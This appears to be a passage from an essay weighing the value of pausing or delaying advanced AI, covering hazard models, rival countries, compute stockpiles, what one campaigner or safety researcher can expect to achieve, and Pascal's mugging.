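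Gan compares the period to climbing a mountain, where each day at high altitude is dangerous and so is each stretch of the ascent. Operating a powerful model is like spending time at high altitude, because the risk builds up with time. Moving to a stronger model is like climbing a stretch of the ascent, because the risk depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes. Slowing down therefore adds days on the mountain without making the ascent safer.

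The benefit of slowing down comes from safety knowledge, which Gan treats as a stock. What researchers learn about today's model continues to protect people from every later one. With *S* as the stock of knowledge, the danger at any moment is

(danger of operating the model + danger per step × speed) × *e*^(−*S*)

so adding about 0.69 to *S* halves every danger from then on. Adding up the danger over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*).

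At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Three quarters of that hazard comes in the last three months, when the models are strongest and capability is rising fastest. A month of safety research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of the remaining hazard.

A pause is worth the danger it removes later minus the danger of operating the current model while everyone waits. For a month at the very start, this is

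0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117

of cumulative hazard. Since the chance of avoiding catastrophe at full speed is 25%, that hazard corresponds to about 0.25 × 0.117, or 2.9 percentage points a month. Per day it is about 0.1 of a point, so one day's delay raises the chance of survival from 25% to about 25.1%.

In Gan's scenario, a single early day of delay reduces the danger by a tenth of a percentage point. That is most of the 0.12-point reduction that the life-expectancy condition requires from a whole year of delay when *p* is 75%. If losing control of AI would kill everyone, the day saves about eight million lives in expectation, compared with the 170,000 people who die while waiting.

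Pausing is worth less in later months, and from month 15.9 it does more harm than good. By then the current model is very dangerous to operate, and less future danger remains for new knowledge to reduce.

Gan did not measure the danger or the productivity of safety research, so the estimate of a tenth of a percentage point a day depends on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group judged that full speed would take 18 months and carry a 75% risk, and that a government cap on each company's risk would cut this to about 40%. Gan represented the cap as a 12-month pause at the start, then calculated how productive research would have to be to produce the 40%. Dividing the 35-point improvement by 365 days also gives about a tenth of a point a day. The model is therefore useful for seeing how the value of a day changes over time, but it adds no independent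 evidence of how large that value is.

A less pessimistic person can rescale the result. If the risk at full speed is 10% and research is just as productive, an extra day early on lowers the risk by about 0.03 percentage points. Halving research productivity roughly halves that reduction. Research would have to be about 50 times less productive before an extra month early on increased the risk of catastrophe, because the first models in the scenario are fairly safe to operate.

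### Why Gan and Bostrom disagree about timing

Bostrom would pause late and Gan would usually pause at the start, partly because they assume the danger arises at different times. In Bostrom's main models, waiting with a finished AGI adds nothing to the ordinary risk of death, so people can pause just before launch, when all of AI's danger is still ahead and can be reduced. In Gan's model, people who pause late have already been through some of the danger, and they spend the pause living with a dangerous system that is already in use.

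Bostrom expects research to become much more productive when the real system arrives, while in Gan's main scenario, its productivity stays constant and early discoveries fully protect later models.

Gan tested these assumptions with a 12-month pause that moves computing power from capability research to safety research. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, the best time to pause is still the start. If instead half of what researchers learn at the beginning no longer applies by the end, the best time moves to month 2.1, but waiting until then brings almost no benefit. With both changes, the best time is month 9.2, when a pause cuts the probability of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for pausing immediately.

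So a rise in productivity of this size isn't enough on its own to justify waiting. In Gan's numbers, pausing too early loses a few points, while pausing much too late can be worse than not pausing at all. I think this is a good reason to prefer the earlier pause when nobody knows how productive safety research will be, although it depends on the first models being fairly safe.

The disagreement is smaller when time is counted from today. Gan's month zero is the day AI fully automates software engineering, and the model doesn't cover earlier periods. Both place the most valuable days in a period when AI is already very powerful. A campaign that wins a day of delay this year shouldn't count on a tenth of a point, because researchers may learn less from today's systems than from those at Gan's starting point.

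### How much risk is a year worth?

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about how much danger a year of delay must remove to be worthwhile. Several participants in the 2025 online exchange about a five-year pause gave a figure:

| View | Least reduction in risk that justifies a year's delay | The same per day, in a million |
|---|---|---|
| One participant, if the only cost of delay is ordinary deaths | 0.002 percentage points | 0.05 |
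| Another participant's guess at what society would endorse | 0.01 points | 0.3 |
| The first participant, all things considered | 0.1 points | 3 |
| The life-expectancy condition, with *p* at 20% and *L* at 1,400 years | 0.54 points | 15 |
| Barnett's guess at common sense | Nearer 1 point than 0.1 | Nearer 27 than 3 |

The participant who gave both 0.002 and 0.1 cares mostly about the long-run future, and so gives relatively little weight to ordinary deaths. The higher figure allows for a war or another shock during the delay, after which less careful people might build powerful AI. The participant put the chance of such a shock at about 1% a year. A second commenter thought 0.1 was still too high, because no government would knowingly accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction to get AGI a year sooner. The first participant replied that governments already tolerate nuclear dangers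 they could reduce, and that people may feel differently about speeding AI up by a year than about declining to slow it down.

Barnett based his guess on how much people spend on medicine. The first participant thought the same sort of evidence could support 0.1. About 0.25% of Americans in their thirties die each year, and giving extra weight to children might cut that figure by half or more.

Justifying a rate above the death rate of 0.76% requires counting some benefit from AI besides longer lives. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) counts other benefits, including much greater prosperity and a wider variety of products.

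But the participants disagreed far more about what a delay would achieve. One thought a well-timed five-year pause could halve the danger. If the danger starts at 20%, the pause would remove ten percentage points, or two a year, which would justify it even at an exchange rate of 1%. Barnett doubted that delay would reduce the danger by more than a tiny amount, so the two would disagree about the pause even if they used the same rate. The rate matters more towards the end of a long pause, when researchers are making slower progress and people have to decide when to end it. One commenter thought there was only about a 7% chance that the world would ever do as much about AI risk as a rate of 1% would justify.

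### Would rivals catch up?

Delay may lose its benefit if someone more reckless uses the time to take the lead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Atkins once directed under an earlier name, wants an international halt and takes this danger seriously. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that an American pause might give about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before someone else reached the same point.

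By a rough calculation, a rival could cancel the benefit of delay. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, each day of delay adds a 1 in 180 chance that the rival wins, and the rival's AI would be 20 percentage points more likely to cause a catastrophe. A day's delay then adds about 0.11 points of risk, which cancels the whole gain in Gan's scenario. This probably overstates the risk from the first days of a pause, when the leader would still be far ahead. The last days before the rival catches up add much more risk. Gan leaves the rival out of the model but caps the delay at 12 months, the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long a rival would need.

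If both sides stop, neither falls behind the other. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would begin with the United States and China and then bring in other countries, using sanctions if necessary. Inspectors would locate the specialised chips that run AI and monitor their use, so neither side would have to take the other's word that it had stopped.

Whether either country would want such an agreement may depend on how much it fears catastrophe compared with losing the race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a leader and a laggard who each choose between racing and pausing. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Unlike Grace's simple games, their model includes the size of the leader's advantage and uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Both countries pause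 if they fear catastrophe enough and race if they fear losing more, with the temptation to race greatest when they are level. Between these extremes, both may prefer a joint pause but need to trust each other, or the leader may pause while the laggard takes the chance to race.

In a simpler case, two equal rivals have agreed to pause, and each keeps an even chance of eventually winning safely. If a safe win scores 1, a loss 0 and a catastrophe −*C*, keeping the agreement has an expected score of 0.5. If breaking it guarantees beating the rival but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, the expected score is 0.85 − 0.15·*C*. The pause is therefore stable if *C* is above about 2.3, meaning that a catastrophe is more than twice as bad as a safe win is good.

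Most people who worry about AI would put *C* far above that. But the governments have to believe it too. Roussel and colleagues think the scope for a stable moratorium is currently limited, though growing as fear of losing control spreads. Their result weakens the claim that rivals must always race, but it doesn't show that these two countries would stop.

### Would computing power pile up?

Chips may keep getting cheaper and more numerous during a pause, and algorithms may keep improving. When the pause ends, companies could advance much faster than they would have without it. Bostrom adds that the world would have missed the chance to learn from living with weaker systems.

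Suppose a company pauses for a year and researchers learn nothing in that time. In Gan's model, the pause still lowers the probability of catastrophe by almost five percentage points if it comes at the start. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so the company resumes with four times as much and spends less time operating each of the more dangerous models. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk.

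This is only a partial reply, because Gan assumes that taking a given step faster doesn't make it more dangerous. People who worry about stockpiled computing power usually fear that faster steps are more dangerous, and Gan acknowledges that if they are, a pause could add risk.

A more convincing reply is that the company could also limit the speed of development after the pause. If it follows the original schedule a year late, development takes an eighth of its computing power instead of half, which leaves the rest for safety research and customers. In one version of Gan's scenario, the company spends a year on nothing but safety research, then follows the original schedule and devotes all its spare computing power to safety. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 2%, or to 8% if research is about 30% less productive than Gan assumes. Customers receive no service for 30 months,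 so over five years they lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have had.

Scher and colleagues would restrict the stockpile directly. Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 calculations, slightly less than some well-known 2025 models needed, and requires monitoring above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Since better algorithms can make up for fewer chips, the draft also restricts some research. This answers the objection in principle, but research is harder to police than a data centre. Scher and colleagues also admit that advances in AI could make their plan less effective and that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

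### What if governments design the pause badly?

A badly designed slowdown can increase the danger even if nobody cheats. One proposal would make companies use older models for their own AI research. Gan finds that if safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the probability of catastrophe by almost 17 percentage points, because it adds time near the end, when the models are most dangerous. Under the same assumption, capping the share of computing power that goes to capability research raises the probability by about five points.

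Gan also compared rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. An early pause that moved computing power into safety lowered the probability of catastrophe under all ten, by 21 to 68 percentage points. Making companies use older models lowered it by as much as 36 points under some assumptions and raised it by as much as 12 under others.

Even when a pause is well timed, its benefit depends on how the company uses the freed computing power. In the main scenario, an early day of pause is worth about 0.2 points if the computing power for capability research goes to safety, but only 0.05 if the company stops all dedicated research and uses everything to serve customers. A campaigner who influences the terms of a pause may therefore do as much good as one who makes it several times longer.

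Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong, besides political backlash against its advocates. Companies might spend their effort on paperwork that doesn't reduce the real risks. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects, and enforcing a strict ban might require a dangerous amount of state power. A pause that came too early might seem pointless, making people less willing to pause again when it would help more. A temporary pause might also become permanent, so that the benefits of AI would never arrive.

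Some kinds of pause avoid several of these problems. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading company using some of its lead to pause, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, but that limit also means it can't last long. A government moratorium can last longer, but carries more risk of bureaucracy and military exemptions. A verified international ban could cover military projects too, but it would be the hardest to end, since nobody would be free to continue the work elsewhere.

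Many of these objections concern delays of months or years. A single day would hardly reduce a country's lead or cause a permanent ban. But campaigners can't ask for a day on its own, only for a law, a treaty or a company policy, and the risks of that measure must be weighed against the benefit of the delay.

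## How much difference can one person expect to make?

Suppose that 10,000 campaigners together have a 1% chance of winning a one-year delay. Their expected delay is 3.65 days, or about 32 seconds per campaigner. Across all 8.2 billion people, 32 seconds adds up to about 8,000 years of life, which is roughly the total remaining lifespan of 200 people who can each expect to live another 40 years.

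The example assumes that delay is good. If *p* is 50%, a good transition gives each person 1,400 years of life and the delay leaves the danger unchanged, the same 32-second delay means existing people lose about 35,000 years of life. If researchers use the time to make AI safer, the benefit can be much larger than 8,000 years. If losing control of AI would kill everyone and an early day of delay lowers that risk by Gan's tenth of a percentage point, 32 seconds saves about 3,000 lives in expectation. If the risk is 20% and research removes only a tenth of it each year, 32 seconds saves about 170.

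The number of campaigners and the chance of success are also invented. With 1,000 campaigners and a 10% chance of success, each campaigner's share of a one-year delay is 53 minutes. With 100,000 campaigners and a 0.1% chance, it is a third of a second.

The 32 seconds is also an average, whereas someone deciding whether to join needs to know their marginal contribution, meaning how much more 10,001 people would achieve than 10,000. The four campaigns below all have 10,000 members and a 1% chance of winning a year, so the average is 32 seconds in each:

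| What decides whether the campaign wins | Expected delay from one more member |
|---|---|
| An outside shock, whatever the campaign's size | None |
| Its size, with the chance of winning growing as the logarithm of the membership | 3.4 seconds |
| Reaching an unknown number of members, equally likely to be anything up to a million | 32 seconds |
| Reaching an unknown number of members, with an even chance that it lies between 10,000 and 20,000 | 26 minutes |

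If the required number of members is equally likely to be anything up to a million, a new member has a one-in-a-million chance of completing it and winning the whole year of delay. If the next 10,000 recruits have an even chance of completing it, each of them has a 1 in 20,000 chance. The objection that one person's effect is negligible is right about the campaign that depends on an outside shock, but badly wrong about a campaign close to its goal, where one more member adds about 410,000 years of life on average.

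### How many microdooms is a career worth?

A microdoom is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, averting one microdoom saves about 8,200 living people in expectation. A simple model posted online in 2023 estimated the value of one more career in AI safety in microdooms.

The model assumes that the field has an ideal size, at which it would reduce the risk by some maximum amount. Below that size, the reduction grows with the logarithm of the workforce, so each doubling achieves as much as the one before. If *W* people work in the field now, *I* is the ideal number and *R* is the maximum reduction, one more person lowers the risk by

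*R* × ln((*W* + 1)/*W*) / ln(*I*)

With 350 workers, an ideal workforce of 100,000 and a maximum reduction of 20 percentage points, adding one worker reduces the risk by 0.2 × ln(351/350) / ln(100,000), or about 49 microdooms, equivalent to about 400,000 lives. With 3,500 workers, the same formula gives about five microdooms. The ideal size matters much less, since raising it to 10 million only lowers the first figure from 49 to 35.

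The field has grown since 2023. A 2025 count found about 600 people doing technical safety work full-time and 500 doing other work, such as policy and advocacy. With 1,100 workers, the formula gives 16 microdooms. The count covered organisations that focus on AI safety, and commenters thought it missed many academics and several Chinese groups. Another rough estimate of about 2,000 people gives nine microdooms. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, but she based her estimate on staffing at the AI companies, and many safety researchers work elsewhere. Training programmes expected to train more than 2,000 fellows in 2026, so the figure for each extra person may soon fall further.

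The more serious weakness is that nobody has measured the 20 percentage points. The logarithm also gives strange results for a small field. It implies that the second person to work on AI safety reduced the risk by 1.2 percentage points, and that the first 350 people achieved half of what 100,000 could.

A second version of the model allows for large differences between people. It assumes that 350 workers reduce the risk by 10 percentage points in total and that a tenth of them do 90% of the good. The median worker then averts 31 microdooms and the mean is 286. Someone who has no idea how good they will be might reasonably use the mean. But the mean is the average contribution of all 350 workers, and an additional person may contribute less. In the logarithmic version, the same 350 people achieve almost the same total reduction, but the marginal figure is only about a sixth of 286.

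Critics have found the same confusion in other estimates. One writer assumed a 10% chance that researchers would avert disaster and divided it by the number of researchers. A commenter replied that 500 researchers would have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would, so the next person adds less than the average. The writer agreed and added a correction. Someone else doubted that returns always diminish, because an organisation of brilliant researchers might solve a problem too hard for any one of them. If so, the person who completes a working team adds more than the average.

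Estimates of this kind also vary enormously with the assumptions. Another writer estimated that one year of safety work is worth about 40 years of life on cautious assumptions and about a million years on central ones. For the cautious estimate, the writer assumed that the entire field had a 1% chance of reducing the risk by 1%, and for the central estimate, a 50% chance of reducing it by 5%. In both cases, the writer divided the total by the number of researchers.

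None of these figures is about campaigners. The 2025 count found only about 80 full-time staff at the organisations it classed as advocacy groups, though it left out volunteers. For 80 advocates, the logarithmic formula gives more than 200 microdooms for one more. But this assumes that 100,000 advocates could reduce the risk by 20 percentage points, and the small number of campaigners is not evidence that campaigning works.

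The models also assume that an extra person helps. Some critics suspect that early warnings about AI inspired the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI, and so brought the danger closer. An effort with a 60% chance of averting ten microdooms and a 40% chance of causing ten would avert only two on average.

### The fifth rescuer

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that it is a mistake to credit each person with an equal share of what a group achieves. It is the first mistake he discusses in the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics".

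He imagines a hundred miners trapped by rising water. Four people can raise the miners' lift by standing on a platform. A fifth person could join them, or could go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. The four would save the miners anyway, so the fifth person would save nobody by joining, and the ten others would die. Joining seems better than saving ten because each of the five people's share would be 20 lives.

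In another version, only four people are available, and one of them could save 50 people elsewhere. That person's equal share of the rescue is 25 lives. But if that person leaves, all 100 miners die, so they should stay. An equal share can therefore be much larger or much smaller than the difference a person makes.

A person who wants to work on AI risk may sometimes not be needed. Some AI safety fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and whoever gets a place contributes only the difference between their work and that of the person who would otherwise have had the place. Someone who joins a march takes nobody's place, but the march may already be large enough.

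Parfit also thought it was a mistake to dismiss benefits because they are too small to notice. In his best-known example, a thousand wounded men lie intensely thirsty in the desert, and a thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart. The men will share the water equally, so each pint gives every man a thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice.

Parfit argues that pain can become less bad by an amount too small to notice. Suppose a hundred people have already poured in their pints. If a difference that nobody can notice never matters, then 101 pints are no better for the men than 100, 102 are no better than 101, and so on up to 1,000. A whole pint each would then relieve their thirst no more than a tenth of a pint, which is absurd. Parfit offers anyone who disagrees another reason to add a pint. The donors together relieve a great deal of suffering, and each should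 take part if they know that enough others will.

This matters for a campaign only if its effect on the date grows smoothly with its size, so that each member gives everyone a few more seconds. In the example of the 10,000 campaigners, there is a 99% chance that they achieve nothing and a 1% chance that everyone gets an extra year, which people would notice. Nobody gets 32 seconds in either case. Whether anybody should act on one member's tiny share of that chance is a separate question from whether the benefit is too small to count.

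### Thresholds and slack

Kagan (2011) distinguishes contributions that are too small to notice from those that usually do nothing but occasionally trigger a large effect. His example of the second kind is buying a chicken from a butcher who orders another 25 whenever he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on how many chickens a farm raises, but one in 25 causes it to raise 25 more. A customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold can therefore expect to add one chicken on average.

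In general, if *n* people act, one of them triggers a total harm *B*, and together they gain a benefit *g*, each person's act has an expected value of

(*g* − *B*)/*n*

The expected value of a purchase is negative whenever the harm is larger than the benefit, however many people take part. If only one in 1,000 purchases triggers an order, each purchase is less likely to trigger one, but the order is correspondingly larger. The same reasoning applies to good effects. If a campaign needs an unknown number of members to win, each member has a small chance of bringing about the entire benefit of winning.

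In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) argues that Kagan's reasoning often fails in practice, because people usually know something about how close they are to the point that triggers a change. He describes a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. By Kagan's reasoning, a customer might expect to cause one extra T-shirt, since one sale in 5,000 would trigger 5,000 more. But sales never come near 18,000, so the customer can expect to cause almost none.

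Budolfson calls the gap between normal sales and the trigger a buffer, and argues that real supply chains have many of them. Shops throw meat away or sell it for dog food, and ranchers who expect a slightly lower price still raise about as many cattle as their land can support. Similarly, when one household switches off its lights, a power station will almost certainly generate the same amount of electricity. Buffers don't have to be large to have this effect, as long as they are reliable.

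Kagan and Budolfson agree that a person should consider the expected effect of an act, but they disagree about when the expected effect equals the average effect. Budolfson's argument is stronger. Not knowing the exact tipping point justifies using the average only if the point could easily be anywhere in the range. Someone who knows that it is far away has to take that into account. This doesn't mean that individual contributions are usually worthless, because people often know much less about a political decision than the T-shirt seller's customers know about his stock.

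### What are the odds of casting the deciding vote?

Voting is a good test because elections have exact thresholds. Parfit cited an estimate that a voter in a large and closely contested American state has about a one in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election. There were then about 200 million Americans, so the expected benefit of one vote is twice the average benefit to each American of the better candidate winning. The vote is therefore worthwhile if that average benefit is more than half the burden of voting. By the same calculation, a one in 100 million chance of causing a year's delay is worth 82 years of life.

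Some people who call voting pointless respond that nobody can tell which candidate is better. That may be true, but it is a different objection, because it would apply equally to someone who could choose the president single-handedly. Similarly, a person can doubt that delay would be good without doubting that campaigners can cause it.

A campaigner can influence more votes than their own. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* quotes Rob Wiblin, Christiano's interviewer, who put the chance that one volunteer swings a presidential election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. On Parfit's figure, a volunteer is worth between ten and 1,000 votes in a contested state. If one candidate's victory made a year's delay one percentage point more likely, a volunteer could expect to add between eight and 820 years of life. Wiblin's range is a rough guess based on past margins and the number of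 active campaigners, and the chance would be well below that range for a volunteer in a state that always votes the same way.

These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that the race might be close. In a simple model, a million other people vote. If one candidate's total is equally likely to be anything from 450,000 to 550,000, the chance of a tie, which one more vote would break, is about 1 in 100,000. If each voter instead independently has a 51% chance of choosing that candidate, the expected lead is 20,000 votes, chance alone rarely moves the candidate's total by more than 1,000, and the probability of a tie falls to about 1 in 10^90.

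Budolfson compares markets with elections of this second sort, in which people reliably know that one side is ahead. But he acknowledges that voters may not know this reliably. Real polls are often wrong by several percentage points, and even a little doubt about the result greatly raises the estimated chance of a tie. Suppose a person is 99% sure that the election is settled, and thinks that if it isn't, any total from 450,000 to 550,000 is equally likely. That person should put the chance of a tie at about 1 in 10 million, which is a hundredth of the original chance but far larger than one in 10^90.

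### Can a person help without making a difference?

Sometimes a person has no chance of changing the outcome. Fanciullo argues in *What Is the Point of Helping?* that this is troubling because, if nobody's act makes a difference, nobody seems to have a reason to avoid acts that are harmful when everyone does them. People who act on their reasons will then produce the bad outcome together.

The philosopher Julia Nefsky thinks an act can help without making a difference. She distinguishes contributions that make progress towards a goal from those that are superfluous (Nefsky 2016, *Featured Philosop-her*). In Parfit's desert example, a pint poured into a half-empty cart seems to bring relief closer, even if no man could feel the effect of that pint alone. A pint poured into a full cart is superfluous because it spills.

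Other philosophers suggest that a person should contribute in order to take part in something good or to express concern. Nefsky (2023) argues in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* that these reasons are not enough by themselves. If adding a pint of water is useless, it is hard to see how anyone who adds one is doing their part in relieving thirst. And a donor who wants to express concern could keep the water and hold up a banner instead.

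Her argument applies well to activism. A person who goes to a protest only to show where they stand could put a poster in the window instead. They have a reason to join the campaign in particular only if they think that it might influence the outcome and that their presence helps.

Nefsky's account is harder to use when a person has to choose between causes. Suppose somebody can spend Saturday at a protest or earning money for a charity that will cure one patient. If attending the protest has a one-in-a-million chance of winning a year's delay, they can compare the two. But if they know that attending has no chance of changing anything and still "helps", it isn't clear how to weigh that help against the patient's cure. One critic has also argued that Nefsky's idea of helping fails a requirement based on her own objection to rival accounts. Her distinction is still useful for spotting wasted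 effort, but a campaigner who wants to compare options needs to estimate the chance of making a difference.

### Where is the tipping point for AI?

An AI law needs a set number of votes to pass, but most campaigners can influence those votes only indirectly. Suppose a campaigner has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing one legislator's mind, that legislator has a 1 in 50 chance of casting the deciding vote, and the law has a 1 in 10 chance of delaying the transition by a month. The campaigner's expected contribution is then about half a second of delay, or 140 years of life summed over everyone alive. These numbers are made up, but it is hard to avoid multiplying the chances in this way, and a campaigner who considers only the first step will greatly overestimate their effect.

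One person's effort can fail to change the outcome at any of these steps. A legislator may ignore the first few hundred letters, or already intend to vote for the law. Even a successful law may delay the transition by less than it seems. If a company is a week ahead of its nearest rival, stopping it for a month delays the transition by only a week unless the rival stops too.

Other decisions respond more gradually to pressure. Governments can give inspectors a little more money or set the limit on training runs a little lower, and a company can lengthen a safety test by a day. Different companies, legislatures and agencies also make many such decisions. Each decision may have its own threshold, but a campaign that influences hundreds of them depends less on any one. Its effect should grow more steadily as the campaign grows, although the total effect may still be small.

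One more marcher will not change an outcome that is practically settled. A government that regards AI as essential to its security, for example, may refuse to pause however many people march this year. But opinion can move quickly, as Grace pointed out about February 2020, and people who organise when a decision is not yet possible may be ready when it is. A vote whose result is already settled is therefore a poor guide to the value of a campaign that will last for several years.

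A general decision to pause AI probably has a threshold that nobody can locate. That makes it more like an uncertain election than Budolfson's T-shirt business, so the average is a better guide than his example would suggest. The average must still be reduced to allow for the possibility that no campaign can change the outcome. Someone who is 90% sure that none can, and who thinks that if one can, the required number of members could be anything up to a million, should expect to add about three seconds, or 820 years of life. Someone who is 99% sure should expect to add a third of a second, or 82 years.

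A campaigner who can find out whether their action is likely to change a decision should stop relying on the average effect. Kagan imagines a light on the butcher's counter that flashes yellow when the next purchase will trigger an order. Someone who knows that a committee is evenly split, and which member is undecided, has similar information. Talking to that member may achieve more than a year of marching outside a parliament that has already decided.

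## Is it reasonable to act on a very small chance?

A campaigner with a one-in-a-million chance of winning a year's delay adds 8,200 years of life on average, but will almost certainly add none. Many people distrust this kind of multiplication because a large enough benefit seems to justify almost anything. They often compare work on AI risk to Pascal's mugging, a case in which someone seems obliged to do something absurd for a tiny chance of an enormous payoff.

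### The mugger's offer

Yudkowsky named the problem in 2007. In *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for huge numbers. 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers of three with 7.6 trillion layers, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But even if the chance that he isn't were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give an unimaginably large number of expected deaths.

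Yudkowsky was thinking about how to design an AI. A person would laugh and walk away, but in a program that strictly maximised expected value, the stranger's threat might override everything else. He wrote that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay, but he had no solution.

One reader suggested that the chances cancel out, because the stranger might be just as likely to kill the people if he got the money. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. The killings are therefore slightly less likely if he is paid, which is enough to favor paying when 3↑↑↑↑3 lives are at stake.

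*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue that uses smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back more money the next day. Pascal sees perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting back ten times the contents, but a much lower chance of getting 2,000 times the contents, because he doubts the mugger has that much money. The mugger then claims magical powers that could deliver any reward. Pascal puts the chance that the man has these powers and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which makes the expected gain 100 happy days. The wallet is worth only one happy day to Pascal, so he hands it over.

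With ordinary promises, Pascal's doubts grew along with the reward. Magic lets the mugger raise the reward while the probability stays where it is.

### Does a high p(doom) answer the charge?

Some people reply that AI safety can't be a Pascal's mugging because p(doom) is high. A philosopher writing online in 2026 disagreed and used another story about a stranger to explain why.

Suppose everybody knows that God will flip a coin at the end of time. Heads sends everyone to heaven, and tails sends everyone to hell. In a dark alley, a stranger offers to make the coin land heads in return for your wallet. You think there is a one in a bajillion chance that he is telling the truth, but he reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. You say this sounds like a Pascal's mugging. He says it can't be, because the probability of hell is 50%.

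The relevant probability is the chance that giving up your wallet sends people to heaven who would otherwise have gone to hell, not the 50%. That chance is at most one in a bajillion, or half that if you allow for the chance that the coin would have landed heads anyway. The offer would be just as bad if it involved an asteroid with an even chance of hitting the Earth instead of God. Likewise, p(doom) is the wrong probability for a campaigner, so anyone defending work on AI risk against the charge has to argue that the person doing it has a high enough chance of averting doom.

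One participant thought that people who cite p(doom) are usually talking about what governments should do. They take for granted that a determined society could greatly reduce the danger, so the only open question is whether the danger is real. The philosopher accepted this. It is fairly safe to assume that the United States government could probably do something about a high p(doom), but not that one reader of an online forum could.

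The philosopher still thought the chance was high enough for individuals to act on, because the outcome is very uncertain and almost anyone can influence a president or the head of an AI company through a chain of at most about four acquaintances. Another participant added that policymakers are easier to reach than people suppose, and that many already distrust large technology companies.

This shows little more than that the chance is far above one in a bajillion, because influence weakens as a message passes from person to person. If each of four people has a 1% chance of persuading the next, the message gets through one time in 100 million, and the president may then ignore it. Direct access to a policymaker is much better evidence that a person could have influence.

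Another reader pointed out that the stranger in the alley will either help or do nothing, whereas someone who works on AI safety may also cause a disaster. Most people in the field think that some respected projects increase the danger, though they disagree about which. The philosopher agreed that both probabilities count. Suppose a campaigner estimates a three in ten million chance of averting disaster and a two in ten million chance of causing one. The net benefit is one in ten million, but it could become a net harm if either estimate is wrong by a factor of two. Evidence that some kinds of campaigning backfire therefore matters even to someone who is willing to act on tiny chances.

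### Why do airlines prepare for one-in-a-million events?

People often act on very small chances without feeling tricked. Another writer on the same forum collected examples and proposed that nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging when the chance is at least one in a million.

Jet engines fail roughly once in 400,000 hours of flying. Airliners can land safely on their remaining engine, pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators, and before each flight they hold a briefing on what to do if an engine stops during take-off. Fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash because of engine failure, and the most recent cases found for this report were from the 1990s. A pilot who skips one briefing therefore raises the chance of a crash by much less than one in a million. Passengers still want the pilot to attend the briefing, and nobody thinks a pilot is gullible for doing so.

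The same goes for engineers who inspect buildings and astronomers who watch for asteroids large enough to wipe out humanity. The chance of such an asteroid hitting the Earth is about one in a million to one in ten million per century. The writer allowed that some of these precautions might cost too much. If so, the reason is that their benefits are too small to justify the cost, and people have to compare the two to find out.

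Even a cut-off of one in a million would be too strict for voting. If a voter's chance of deciding an election is between 1/n and 10/n, where n is the number of voters, it falls below one in a million whenever more than ten million people vote. The writer therefore suggested asking whether the chance reaches one in a million under at least one reasonable way of grouping the actions. For example, crossing a road once without looking might carry about an eight-in-a-million risk of injury, but a habit of never looking is much more dangerous.

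### Does it matter that the transition happens only once?

Airlines make millions of flights a year, so a precaution that prevents one crash per million flights will prevent several crashes a year, and investigators can check that it works. The transition to superhuman AI will happen once, so a precaution with a small chance of helping won't get repeated chances to work or be tested.

Philosophers have also used seatbelts to defend acting on small chances. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* points out that although a single drive is very safe, a seatbelt guards against a lifetime risk of serious harm of about 1 in 100. Wearing one is sensible, but it doesn't follow that people should make large sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous payoff.

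The philosopher Bradley Monton uses this to object to maximising expected value in general. Gamblers who take good bets thousands of times will almost certainly end up ahead, but people live only once and may never get enough chances for a long shot to pay off. Wilkinson (2022) replies in *In Defense of Fanaticism* that this is a reasonable worry about your own life but a weaker one about morality. How well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people, and if they all maximise expected value, some of their long shots will succeed.

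Wilkinson's reply works better for altruists in general than for members of one campaign. If a million people work on a million unrelated problems, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 63%. A million people campaigning for the same pause will mostly win or lose together. But I don't think this gives any of them a reason not to campaign. An astronomer who deflects an asteroid does no less good if it is the only one that will ever threaten the Earth. Repetition makes success more certain and the odds easier to measure, but only the easier measurement should matter much to somebody who wants to help other people.

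### What if the probability is a guess?

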